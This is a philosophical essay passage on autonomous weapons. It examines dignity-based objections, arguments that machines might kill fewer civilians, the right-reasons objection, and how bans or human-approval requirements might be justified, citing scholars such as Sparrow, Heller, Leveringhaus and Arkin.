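If killing by machine violates human dignity, it does so regardless of how many people object or how easily a chatbot could change their minds. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) advise campaigners to rely more on dignity than on the objection that machines cannot tell fighters from civilians. Engineers might solve that problem, but an objection to letting machines decide to kill at all is less vulnerable to "technological fixes".

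The ICRC examined the idea in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report on a two-day meeting with outside experts, including Sparrow and the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus. Earlier campaigns against weapons had concentrated on their effects, such as blindness, but the ICRC explained that with autonomous weapons people are also concerned about process. It matters how a person dies, including how someone decided to kill him, even if he was a lawful target. The ICRC thought this especially relevant to how combatants treat each other, so its analysis covers front-line fighters, whom its legal arguments mostly don't help.

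Someone who says that the drone violated dignity may mean that no person recognised the fighter as a fellow human being before he died, that the weapon treated him as an object, that he had no chance of mercy, or that the society that sent the drone degraded itself. Each of these claims needs its own defence, because an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

### Must the killer recognise the victim?

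Sparrow's argument about recognition begins with a 1972 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever one person intentionally does to another should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Nagel thought a soldier could meet this requirement even while killing. The soldier shoots an enemy because that man is fighting him, and would have to stop if the man surrendered. Bombing the man's family to break his will would not meet the requirement, because they have done nothing to make themselves targets.

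On this view, a soldier may kill an enemy only while acknowledging him as a person, and only another person can give that acknowledgement. If a machine picks the target, nobody acknowledges the man who dies, and this wrongs him by violating his dignity in a way that an identical shot from a soldier would not.

Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of law. According to Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2018), Asaro thinks the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. Someone has to weigh the evidence and consider other readings before forming an opinion. He holds that justice requires a human being to do this before anyone takes a life. A machine that reached the right answer would still not meet that requirement.

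But a human officer launched the drone. If the drone is only her tool, as Sparrow grants it may be, then her attitude is the one that matters. She doesn't know whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or a soldier who lays a landmine. Sparrow admits that these comparisons may make people more uneasy about missiles and mines instead of less uneasy about drones. Still, he thinks it might be unfair to reject autonomous weapons on this ground while armies keep using other weapons that kill unknown people, so he rests his case mainly on social convention.

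In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) distinguishes a person's large choice to attack enemy combatants from the machine's small choice to kill this combatant and not the one beside him. He compares the small choice to the effect of a mortar shell fired at an enemy position, where some men die and others live, and nobody may ever know why. If the shell doesn't violate the dignity of the men it kills, he sees no reason to think the machine's choice does.

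A defender of the recognition argument might answer that the mortar operator at least knows what it is to be alive and to risk dying. Leveringhaus doubts that this helps, because modern armies often kill without much thought for the value of life. In NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they bombed. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does. A campaigner could consistently say that the bombing was wrong too, but would then object to most of modern war.

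The same problem arises if recognition means that a person must intend each particular killing. The ICRC's report describes the view that people may let a machine carry out a task but must apply human intent to each decision to kill. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), replies that armies have long used weapons and tactics that fail this test. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, searches for any submarine within range. Soldiers who lay down barrage fire try to fill an area with bullets or shells and may have no particular person in mind.

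Soldiers at close range don't reliably recognise their victims either, so if the wrong is a lack of recognition, people commit it too. Heller, an international lawyer, argues that people in a firefight are mostly trying to survive and seldom contemplate what it means to take a life. Others kill out of hatred. A defender can reply that a hateful soldier is failing to do something he could have done, and that his officers can tell him so. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks human failings make the standard pointless, but the soldier's victim still received no more recognition than the man the drone shot, and was despised as well.

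### A person as zeros and ones

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, raised a different objection in a 2016 presentation that the ICRC quotes. He told delegates in Geneva that people targeted by such weapons "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". His argument assumes that nobody may treat a human being as a mere object. The weapon's sensors register only measurements, and its software releases force when these match a stored description. If no person makes a deliberate enough choice about the individual, the match alone determines whether he dies, and those who use the weapon have treated him as an object.

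The philosophers Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn compare the machine to a high-tech mousetrap, which is good enough for a mouse but not for a human being. In a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapon systems*, Ariadna Pop asks what such claims add to the ordinary objection to killing. Immanuel Kant thought people have dignity because they can make their own choices, and any bullet that kills a person destroys that ability.

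Pop also considers the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that dignity is a kind of rank, and that modern law gives everyone the respect once reserved for nobles. On that view, it might be an insult to be killed by a lesser thing, much as a condemned nobleman entitled to the sword might have resented being hanged. But Pop notes that campaigners don't make this argument. Anyone making it would also have to explain why being killed by a machine is more degrading than being killed by a shell splinter.

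Heller thinks armies already reduce people to data. In what the United States calls signature strikes, human drone operators attack groups of men because their behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who the men are. The law of war also allows soldiers to target people by category. Heller points out that a soldier may lawfully attack someone in enemy uniform, even someone asleep, as long as that person hasn't surrendered and isn't wounded.

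Heyns also objected that the weapons cannot consider "whether there is no other way out". Human rights law requires police officers to consider this, but most states don't think the law of war requires a soldier to look for another way out before shooting an enemy fighter. Heyns's argument is therefore much stronger against an armed police robot than against the front-line drone.

Some critics doubt that the dead would care who or what chose them. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more psychological harm from drone killings, but Heller answers that those drones had human operators. He adds that a person about to die from a distant missile can't know whether a machine selected him. This is a good reply to the claim about suffering, but it doesn't answer the claim that the weapon's users treated him as an object. People can wrong a man by mocking him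 behind his back even if he never finds out. Sparrow similarly argues that an officer who launches an autonomous aircraft instead of a helicopter has chosen a different means of killing, even if the same missile hits the target.

The clearest legal example of dignity overriding good results comes from Germany. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in February 2006, even though shooting down such a plane might save thousands of people. The court held that a state that killed the helpless passengers and crew to save people on the ground would be treating them as objects of a rescue operation. It rejected the argument of the law's supporters that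 the passengers would die within minutes anyway, because a human life has the same dignity however little of it remains.

This ruling supports the view that dignity can forbid an act with good consequences. It gives less support to the objection to delegating such decisions to machines, because the minister would have made the decision personally, knowing that innocent people would die. Her awareness of their humanity would not have made the order acceptable.

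The court also said that the state could shoot down a plane carrying only hijackers. This would respect them as people, because it would hold them responsible for what they had chosen to do, and they could save themselves by giving up. An enemy fighter resembles the hijackers more than the passengers, because he is taking part in the fighting and can surrender. The resemblance is imperfect, since he may be a conscript, a soldier who obeys the laws of war is not a criminal, and the court was considering a law for peacetime emergencies. But the court gave no reason to think that an attacker's dignity depends on whether a pilot or a program aims the missile.

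### No chance of mercy

Heyns also objected that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. This argument assumes that someone about to die should have a chance that his killer will relent. Only a being that can feel pity can relent in this way, so an army that replaces soldiers with machines takes that chance away from the target. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* likewise observes that people can choose not to kill even when killing would be permissible.

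Leveringhaus defends a version of this argument that doesn't depend on dignity. He thinks the ability to refuse an order is an important part of human agency. A combatant has no right to be spared by his enemies, but killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and pity can be a good reason to hold fire. Once an autonomous weapon has singled out a person, it will carry out its program, and nobody can change their mind about killing him.

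Soldiers sometimes feel such reluctance. In his memoir *Good-Bye to All That* (1929), the poet Robert Graves recalls watching through a telescopic sight as a German soldier took a bath during the First World War. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

The law allowed both Graves and the sergeant to shoot the German. His only hope was that whoever held the rifle would be squeamish, as Graves briefly was. Few people would say that the sergeant violated the German's dignity by being less squeamish, and Graves himself was willing to delegate the shooting to him. If that is right, a soldier may show mercy but doesn't owe it, and a machine that cannot show mercy does not deny the fighter anything he could claim.

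Distance weakens the argument further, since a mortar crew cannot hear a man plead. Leveringhaus replies that even the pilot of a high-flying bomber has to decide whether to press the button, while an autonomous weapon removes people from the decision once it is on its way. But some missiles cannot be recalled after launch either, and a mine may lie in place for years before it kills. The autonomous drone differs mainly in how much time can pass between the last human choice and the death. A shell lands within a minute or so, but a drone might search for hours, during which the fighter might do something that would have made a soldier hesitate. He therefore loses a small chance of mercy if the drone replaced a rifleman, but probably nothing if it replaced artillery.

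Heller also describes reasons someone might prefer to be killed by a machine. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a human killer adds anguish, because the victim knows the killer could take pity on him and will not. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin points out that a machine would kill without racial or religious hatred. A soldier who is free to show mercy is also free to be cruel, and replacing him with a machine removes both possibilities. Armies can punish criminal cruelty without giving up mercy, but a soldier who lawfully shoots an enemy and enjoys it has committed no crime.

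The mercy argument is also partly about outcomes, although campaigners present it as an argument about who decides. If soldiers sometimes spare lawful targets and drones never do, the drones will kill more people. An army could reduce that difference by programming its drones to hold fire on anyone who is bathing or asleep. If the drones then spared as many people as soldiers do, those people would owe their lives to a rule instead of someone's pity, but it is hard to believe they would mind. The officer who wrote the rule may also have felt pity.

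Leveringhaus accepts that his argument doesn't rule out autonomous weapons. He thinks something is lost when artificial agency replaces human agency, and that an army needs a good justification for that loss.

### The dignity of those who delegate

According to Sharkey, Heyns thought that using autonomous weapons also compromises the dignity of the people in whose name an army attacks. Deciding whether to kill is among the gravest moral decisions anyone can make, and making moral decisions is part of being a moral person. A society that leaves that decision to machines gives up some of its moral agency. This argument, if it works, doesn't depend on whether the fighter who was killed would have cared that a machine made the decision.

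The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that calling such killing a violation of dignity stretches the word too far. As Sharkey reports, he applies dignity only to individuals, so he rejects the idea that delegating decisions to kill offends the dignity of humanity as a whole. He also complains that people treat dignity as if it covered all of morality, in which case every immoral act would violate it. Sharkey finds his restriction to individuals a little contentious because other writers take collective dignity seriously.

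Even if societies can have dignity, it is unclear why this kind of delegation would damage it. Most people never decide whether to kill someone, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Voters already leave these decisions to soldiers they have never met. A conscript might be relieved to learn that a machine would do the killing for him.

A machine's lawful killing might still be wrong because nobody would feel its weight. Rosert and Sauer object to an army that spares its soldiers the moral burden of killing by outsourcing it. Heller replies that people often kill without feeling that burden. One drone operator told the writer Peter Singer that remote combat was "like a video game". Heller adds that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may feel especially responsible for it. Whether these weapons make people callous is a question about their effects, which researchers could study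 but an appeal to dignity cannot settle.

Two legal decisions come closer to the idea that a practice can degrade the people who take part in it. In the 1990s the company Omega ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where customers fired laser guns at sensors on each other's jackets. The local authorities banned games of simulated killing, and the German courts agreed that such games offended human dignity by encouraging players to deny other people the respect they are due. Omega argued that the ban interfered with trade in services within the European Union, since it bought equipment from a British company. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could impose the ban, because protecting dignity is a legitimate reason to restrict trade and a country may act on its own conception of dignity even if other members, such as Britain, allow the same game.

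The other decision concerned Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who was paid to let nightclub customers throw him onto an airbed. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned the show there, and France's highest administrative court later upheld the ban because it regarded respect for dignity as part of public order. Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of experts that monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. He said that the ban discriminated against him and that losing his job, rather than being thrown, violated his dignity. In *Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the committee found no discrimination. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, including dignity. It also accepted that France had an objective reason to apply the ban only to people with dwarfism, because only they could be thrown.

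The players in Bonn had consented, and nobody was trying to hurt them. Wackenheim wore protective clothing and insisted that he wasn't degraded. The authorities stopped both practices anyway. These cases help campaigners answer the claim that a dead fighter might not have cared whether a person or a machine chose him as a target, because a state may consider a practice degrading even when the person concerned disagrees.

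But the European court and the committee held only that Germany and France could ban these practices, not that the practices violated dignity everywhere. Their decisions would therefore help a government that wanted to ban autonomous weapons more than someone trying to prove that such weapons are already wrong. A country also gives up much less when it closes a game or a nightclub act than when it forgoes a weapon.

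The comparison with the laserdrome may even count against human control. Its customers aimed at other people for fun. A pilot who chases a soldier across a screen comes much closer to that than an officer who launches an autonomous drone and doesn't aim at anyone. Wackenheim's customers made a spectacle of his body, whereas a front-line fighter may die with nobody watching. Publishing film of such deaths for entertainment is degrading, but armies can do that with piloted drones too.

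### Is dignity too elastic?

Wackenheim and the mayor both appealed to dignity. Leveringhaus notes that both sides of the debate about physician-assisted suicide do the same, and that dignity often fails to settle difficult moral questions. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it an "essentially open concept". This openness helped governments with very different beliefs endorse the word when the United Nations put it into the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but it makes dignity less useful for deciding whether a particular killing was wrong.

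People also use "dignity" to mean different things. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that they sometimes apply it to the moral person and sometimes to the person others see. Sharkey describes a related paradox. People say that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that nobody can lose it. The usual solution is to distinguish the worth that every human being always has from the standing that humiliation can take away. A drone cannot destroy a fighter's worth, so anyone who says it violated his dignity has to explain how it failed to respect that worth.

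Birnbacher addresses the vagueness by tying dignity to a short list of individual rights. He tentatively includes protection against severe humiliation, a minimum of freedom, help in severe need, a minimum quality of life, and the right not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. None of these rights distinguishes the drone from a rifle. The drone ends the fighter's freedom by killing him, as a rifle would. His enemies aren't using him as a means either, since they would have been just as satisfied if he had never joined the fight.

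Birnbacher is more worried about civilians. He thinks living under unpredictable weapons could cause them dread intense enough to violate their dignity, though Sharkey notes that piloted drones can have the same effect. Birnbacher sets combatants aside because they know what war involves and may have been able to opt out, which is a poor reason when the soldiers are conscripts. Even so, his list shows that most of the case against the drone fails once someone has to name the right it violates. Pop goes further and suggests leaving dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means.

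Dignity can also count in favour of a machine. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, considers the idea that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. He imagines a university that sends an autonomous robot into a derelict building to exterminate disease-carrying pests. Many people would be comfortable with this, but not with a robot that hunted human beings, even one as accurate as a person.

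Kahn is willing to assume that using such a weapon expresses contempt. But he distinguishes basic dignity, which torture, rape and slavery violate, from a less urgent kind that contempt alone would offend. He thinks respect for basic dignity could require a commander to use an autonomous weapon if the only available soldiers were likely to attack civilians and the weapon was not. Jenkins and Purves similarly suggest that if an army may send soldiers, it can send autonomous weapons instead without disrespect when it expects the weapons to kill fewer civilians.

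These are reasonable objections to the claim that dignity always forbids autonomous weapons, although Kahn admits that he ranks the two kinds of dignity "rather dogmatically". They don't justify the front-line drone, because there were no civilians for it to protect. Kahn accepts that if these weapons express contempt, an army may not use them in many situations. One such situation might be a lawful killing that a soldier could have carried out just as well. But he would still need a reason to think that the drone expresses contempt and a mortar shell doesn't.

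### What the drone does that a mortar shell does not

A mortar shell doesn't distinguish between the men it lands among, but the drone selects one man because of something its sensors detected about him. This suggests a narrower version of the recognition argument. Many weapons kill people whom nobody has recognised as individuals, but an autonomous weapon singles out an individual without anyone having judged him. As The Strategy Bridge puts it, if people may not treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let "a mere means" decide how to treat persons.

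The narrower argument also helps explain why the ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons that target people directly. A torpedo that selects a submarine may kill everyone inside, but it classifies vessels rather than people.

Heller would object that the drone only carries out a rule that people gave it and decides nothing itself. The rule might be to fire when a camera image matches a stored one with a probability of more than 95%. He is right that the machine has no will of its own. But when software has been trained on examples to recognize enemy fighters, there may be no rule that anyone can state, and the officer who launched the drone may be unable to explain why it selected this man. The decision is hers in the sense that she is responsible for it, but that doesn't mean she judged him.

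A harder problem is that if sorting people is what makes the drone offensive, an army could remove the offence by making the drone less discriminating. A drone that fired at random into a trench would resemble a mortar shell, but it would also kill the wounded man whom a more discriminating drone would have spared. It would be absurd to prefer this for the sake of dignity. A defender of the dignity objection can avoid this result by letting a machine call off an attack when it detects a wounded man, while allowing only a person to single someone out to die. This rule is coherent, and an army could follow it wherever its communications worked.

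It is still doubtful that the front-line fighter was badly wronged. The law lets a soldier who faces two enemy fighters shoot whichever is closer or easier to hit, and he owes neither an explanation. When the drone chose between the same two men, it replaced a choice that required almost no judgement about them as people. Of these dignity arguments, only the narrower recognition argument rests on something peculiar to machine decisions, but in a lawful killing of this kind the wrong is slight, if it is a wrong at all. The wrong would be much more serious if the victim had a right to someone's individual judgement, as a suspect does before a police officer shoots him.

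## Could a limit be justified if machines made better decisions?

The dignity arguments show at most that lawful killing by a machine is slightly wrong. A government could concede this but reply that a soldier in the drone's place might panic and shoot a farmer. If machines made fewer such mistakes than people, a rule that left the decision to people would lead to more civilian deaths.

### The case for the machines

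The best-known version of this argument is American roboticist Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Arkin expects machines to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though not to behave perfectly in battle. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It can have better sensors than a person and combine more information before firing. It feels neither fear nor anger. It can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Arkin cites this as part of the reason the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might discourage soldiers from committing them.

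Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. About 17% thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for hurting or killing an innocent person, little more than half of the soldiers (55%) and a minority of the marines (40%) agreed.

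These figures show that the human standard is low, but they don't measure how often soldiers kill people they have no right to kill. Arkin's claims about machines were forecasts. He listed reliable recognition of civilians among the "daunting problems" still to solve, and in a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament office he thought ethical software for the battlefield was probably a decade or two away. The US Army Research Office has funded some of his work, which is a reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them. Sparrow thinks Arkin underestimates how much context matters. For example, in some countries men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. But Sparrow accepts that the problem is much easier in restricted settings.

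The benefits also depend on who programs the machine. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that breaks a stored rule or doesn't serve a commander's order. The philosopher Don Howard defends the design in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. He argues that a drone built this way would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in 2015, because its software would have listed the hospital as off-limits. That is plausible if somebody had entered the right coordinates. But Howard concedes that another army could program its machines to fire by default. A commander who wants a massacre needs soldiers willing to carry it out, and some may refuse, but a machine without Arkin's safeguards would carry out the order.

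The philosopher Erich Riesen defends autonomous weapons with an argument that doesn't depend on their obeying the laws of war better than human-operated weapons. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the Blog of the APA, he starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones. An army fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to a risk of death that it could avoid without becoming less effective. Riesen adds psychological risk, such as post-traumatic stress, and moral risk, the chance that a soldier will become guilty of a wrongful killing. He argues that autonomous weapons would reduce all these risks because fewer people would have to make decisions about killing.

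Riesen also points out that robots could use non-lethal weapons where soldiers seldom can without endangering themselves, because losing a robot costs only money. A robot might even be able to destroy a fighter's rifle and leave him alive. If so, the front-line fighter would be better off facing the robot than a soldier. Riesen acknowledges that remotely piloted machines share this advantage. He argues that there are strong reasons to keep developing autonomous weapons and that states should not ban them, "at least not now", but he doesn't claim that armies should use them all things considered.

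Riesen's point about moral risk is the least convincing. He thinks it is better for designers, testers and regulators to share the guilt for a mistaken killing than for one young soldier to bear it all. Shared guilt may well be easier to live with, but people who share the blame with hundreds of others may be less careful. Although Riesen replies that spreading responsibility cannot change how a machine behaves, it can change how thoroughly engineers test the machine.

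### Parity and superiority

If soldiers and machines produce equally good outcomes, even a slight objection to letting machines decide can justify a limit. But Riesen's argument shows how demanding that assumption is, because the outcomes have to include the army's own losses. If soldiers and machines kill equally few civilians but some of the soldiers die, a limit still leads to more deaths.

If machines made better decisions, a limit on their use would lead to additional deaths. A defender of the limit would need either an objection serious enough to outweigh those deaths or a reason not to weigh them against the objection. Most Americans in the drone experiment dropped their preference for a human pilot when the autonomous drone was safer.

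### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser proposed an objection meant to hold however good machines became. They first argued that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a computer that follows rules cannot exercise it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) answers that a machine could learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. That answer doesn't affect the second argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, which is that even a machine that always did what morality permits would not be doing it for a moral reason.

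They illustrate the point with two soldiers who fight in a just war and obey the laws of war. One is a racist who kills because he hates the enemy. The other is a sociopath who doesn't regard another person's suffering as a reason against anything. Purves and his colleagues think it would be wrong to send either man to fight. They compare the machine to the sociopath, since it can act correctly but cannot care that somebody will die.

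Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine may make fewer factual mistakes than a soldier, such as taking a shovel for a rifle, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. It would be hard to tell the people the soldier shoots by mistake that his better reasons made up for the mistake.

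The sociopath may also be a misleading example. People probably would object to having him in the army because they doubt that he would follow the rules when nobody was watching. The example stipulates that he will, but the doubt is hard to suppress. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, adds that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons. A machine that cannot hate may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good reasons.

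Another reply is that the reasons should come from the people using the weapon. An officer who launches a drone to defend her country, and chooses it because it spares civilians, has excellent reasons. Purves and his colleagues can still object that nobody had a moral reason for killing the particular man the drone killed. But a soldier who shoots the nearer of two enemies hardly has a moral reason for killing that one in particular either.

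In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) tries to refute the objection by imagining a war in which machines fight only machines, in a zone without people. Madock thinks the right-reasons argument would absurdly imply that the weapons are wrong even there, where nobody dies. This reply fails because the argument is about decisions over life and death, and such a war involves none. Madock's claim that preventing deaths matters more than the killer's motives is more persuasive. Purves and his colleagues partly agree. They think the machines' lack of moral reasons counts strongly against the weapons, but accept that much better conduct could outweigh it.

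### Driverless cars

A driverless car may also have to make a decision that affects who dies. If its brakes fail, it might have to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting a wall, and it would not choose for moral reasons. Anyone who thinks that only a being that acts for moral reasons may make such decisions seems committed to opposing driverless cars too.

Purves and his colleagues answered that driverless cars exist to make travel safer and would make lethal decisions only rarely, whereas autonomous weapons exist to make such decisions and would make them constantly. They added that if their argument did rule out driverless cars, they could accept that.

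Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, accuses the weapons' critics of a double standard. Philosophers look for solutions when a driverless car might malfunction, or might kill someone without anybody clearly being to blame, but many of them call for a ban when a weapon raises the same problems. Dombrovszki also rejects both of the answers above. He would count only accidental civilian deaths, since enemy fighters are legitimate targets, and this makes the difference in frequency much smaller. He also argues that a weapon's purpose in a just war includes protecting people. He adds that commanders' intentions matter more than soldiers', and that armies want machines without moral feelings because such machines follow orders precisely.

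The charge is fair for malfunctions and blame, but weaker for the decision to kill. Leaving lawful targets out of the count assumes that killing them by machine raises no moral problem, which is the point in dispute. Unlike a driverless car, a drone that works perfectly kills the man it selected. Safer cars also reduce the risk to almost everyone who uses the roads, including most of the people they might hit, but a fighter gains nothing from a drone that is better at finding him.

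The comparison with driving does hold for civilians. Their deaths, like deaths on the road, are accidents, and they benefit when accidents become rarer. Few people would keep a dangerous human driver on the road just because he is capable of acting for moral reasons. A villager near the front could likewise object to keeping a dangerous human pilot for that reason.

### What a ban would cost

An example with invented numbers shows how bad a delegated killing would have to be to justify a ban. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, each of which kills one lawful target. The attacks also kill 40 civilians if people choose the targets, but 30 if machines do.

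A ban on the machines prevents 1,000 delegated killings but leads to 10 more civilian deaths. The 1,000 fighters die in either case, so the ban prevents only the additional wrong of letting a machine choose them. People should support the ban if they think each such wrong is more than 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, times as bad as a civilian death, and oppose it if they think it is less bad than that. Counting the 30 civilians as victims of delegation too would barely change this threshold.

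If the machines improve and kill only 5 civilians, the ban results in 35 more civilian deaths and the break-even figure rises to 0.035. If they kill none, it reaches its maximum of 0.04, because people kill only 40 civilians in the same attacks. Someone who believed that each delegated killing was a twentieth (0.05) as bad as a civilian death would therefore favour the ban however good the machines became. The maximum depends on how many civilians people kill, so if they killed 400 in the same attacks, machines that killed none would raise the figure to 0.4.

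Riesen would want to include soldiers. If 20 of the army's own troops also died in the human attacks, and a soldier's life counted as much as a civilian's, the original figure of 0.01 would become 0.03. It would stay near 0.01 if the people choosing the targets were flying drones from a safe distance.

An absolute prohibition would forbid the machines even if people killed 400 civilians and machines killed none. Its defenders can reply that a prohibition rules out an act without weighing the consequences. Someone can refuse to torture a prisoner without calculating that torture is worse than a thousand deaths, because she thinks there are things she must not do, even if other people will then do something terrible.

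That reply works best when someone else would cause the deaths. An army that gives up the machines kills the additional civilians itself. An absolutist can still point out that it kills them by accident, whereas it would delegate the other killings on purpose. Many people accept that distinction, and the law of war relies on it. But the distinction would have to be very strong to justify civilian deaths, however many, in order to avoid what may be a slight wrong.

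### Can the wrongs be added up?

The calculation assumes that 1,000 small wrongs are 1,000 times as bad as one. Many philosophers reject adding up wrongs this way. Most people would not let a woman die to spare any number of others a headache. If the wrong to each fighter is slight, no fighter's complaint comes close to that of a civilian who loses her life, however many fighters there are. Refusing to add up the wrongs would then count against the ban, even if the machines saved only one civilian.

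Riesen thinks it is better for 100 people to suffer one unit of pain each than for one person to suffer 100 units, because pain gets disproportionately worse as it intensifies. He argues that guilt works the same way. If being wronged does too, adding up small wrongs spread over many fighters overstates how bad they are.

The result changes if each wrong is serious. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings. On this view the fighter still has that right against the drone, and killing him begins to resemble killing someone who was not a legitimate target. That would be far worse than 0.04 of a civilian death. But soldiers have probably never accepted such terms. Armies have laid mines for generations, and a soldier who objected to being killed by one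 would usually be objecting to the danger, not to the absence of a human opponent.

Refusing to add up wrongs doesn't automatically favour a ban, either. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without adding up harms. Their defence depends on whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. The death totals don't show this, because the 30 civilians whom the machines kill need not be among the 40 whom people would have killed. Suppose the machines often mistake farmers with long tools for riflemen, an error soldiers seldom make. Ten fewer civilians would die overall, but farmers would be in more danger than before and could reasonably ask why they should face more risk for everybody else's safety.

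### Four forms of limit

A limit doesn't have to be absolute. The table applies four forms to the invented attacks, in which people kill 40 civilians.

| Form of limit | Machines kill 40 | Machines kill 30 | Machines kill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Overridable if machines save at least 20 lives | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Provisional, until tests show that machines are at least as reliable as people | Allowed after the tests | Allowed after the tests | Allowed after the tests |
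| A person must approve each target | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |

An overridable limit suits people who think delegation is wrong but that saving enough lives could outweigh the wrong, which is roughly the position of Purves and his colleagues. The threshold of 20 lives in the table amounts to treating each delegated killing as 0.02 of a civilian death. Nobody has a good way to choose that number, and the army that wanted the weapon would probably also count the lives it saved.

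A provisional limit treats delegation as dangerous until someone proves it safe. Howard proposes one based on the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 already requires. Government experts would specify what each kind of weapon must be able to do. A missile that attacks tanks might only have to distinguish them from passenger vehicles, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would need much finer judgement. Manufacturers would demonstrate their weapons in realistic tests without revealing the technology, and states might file certificates with the United Nations or the ICRC. Howard accepts, for political reasons, that each state would still certify its own weapons.

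It is also hard to say when a weapon has passed. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the assumption that reliability is one simple measure. A machine might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do across 1,000 attacks but more in market towns. It would then make sense to lift the limit in open desert and keep it in towns. The tests also need a human standard for comparison. Arkin would accept the average soldier, but other scholars ask for a competent and conscientious one, and the difference could be large.

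*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that those who want a universal ban must meet a heavy burden of proof, because they are asking governments to give up a technology that could transform war. It concludes that none of their objections meets it. This demand is reasonable for a permanent ban but less so for a provisional one, because civilians would bear much of the risk if the army was wrong about its weapon. A provisional limit on use would also let armies keep developing and testing, which avoids Riesen's main complaint about a ban. But it cannot satisfy anyone who objects on principle, since it would end as soon as the machine was shown to perform well enough.

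### Is approval worth anything?

Requiring a person to approve each target seems to combine the machine's accuracy with a human decision. MacIntosh reports that the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that a human should decide just before the weapon takes effect, because that is the last chance to reconsider. But according to Arandjelović (2023), the philosopher Susanne Burri thinks it is enough for a conscientious commander to choose suitable circumstances for using the weapon.

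O'Connell's last chance is worth having only if the person might say no. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. People decided to fire, but they had only about a minute and had been trained to trust the system. People can also introduce errors of their own. The Vincennes's equipment correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

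When a person merely confirms what the software proposes, approval adds almost nothing. It saves no civilians, because the operator never rejects a target. It also doesn't answer the right-reasons objection, since someone who knows nothing about the man on the screen has no moral reason for killing him in particular. It does provide someone to blame, but blaming the operator for a mistake he could not have noticed would be unfair. Approval also has drawbacks. As Madock explains, Sparrow argued in an earlier paper that constant supervision would become a disadvantage as fighting speeds up and enemies attack the communication links.

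An army could test whether its operators are really deciding. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to check that staff are paying attention. A targeting system could occasionally show operators a false target, such as a recording of a man carrying a shovel, with the weapon disconnected. An operator who approves every false target isn't exercising control, but one who rejects most of them, and seldom rejects real fighters, is adding something the machine lacks.

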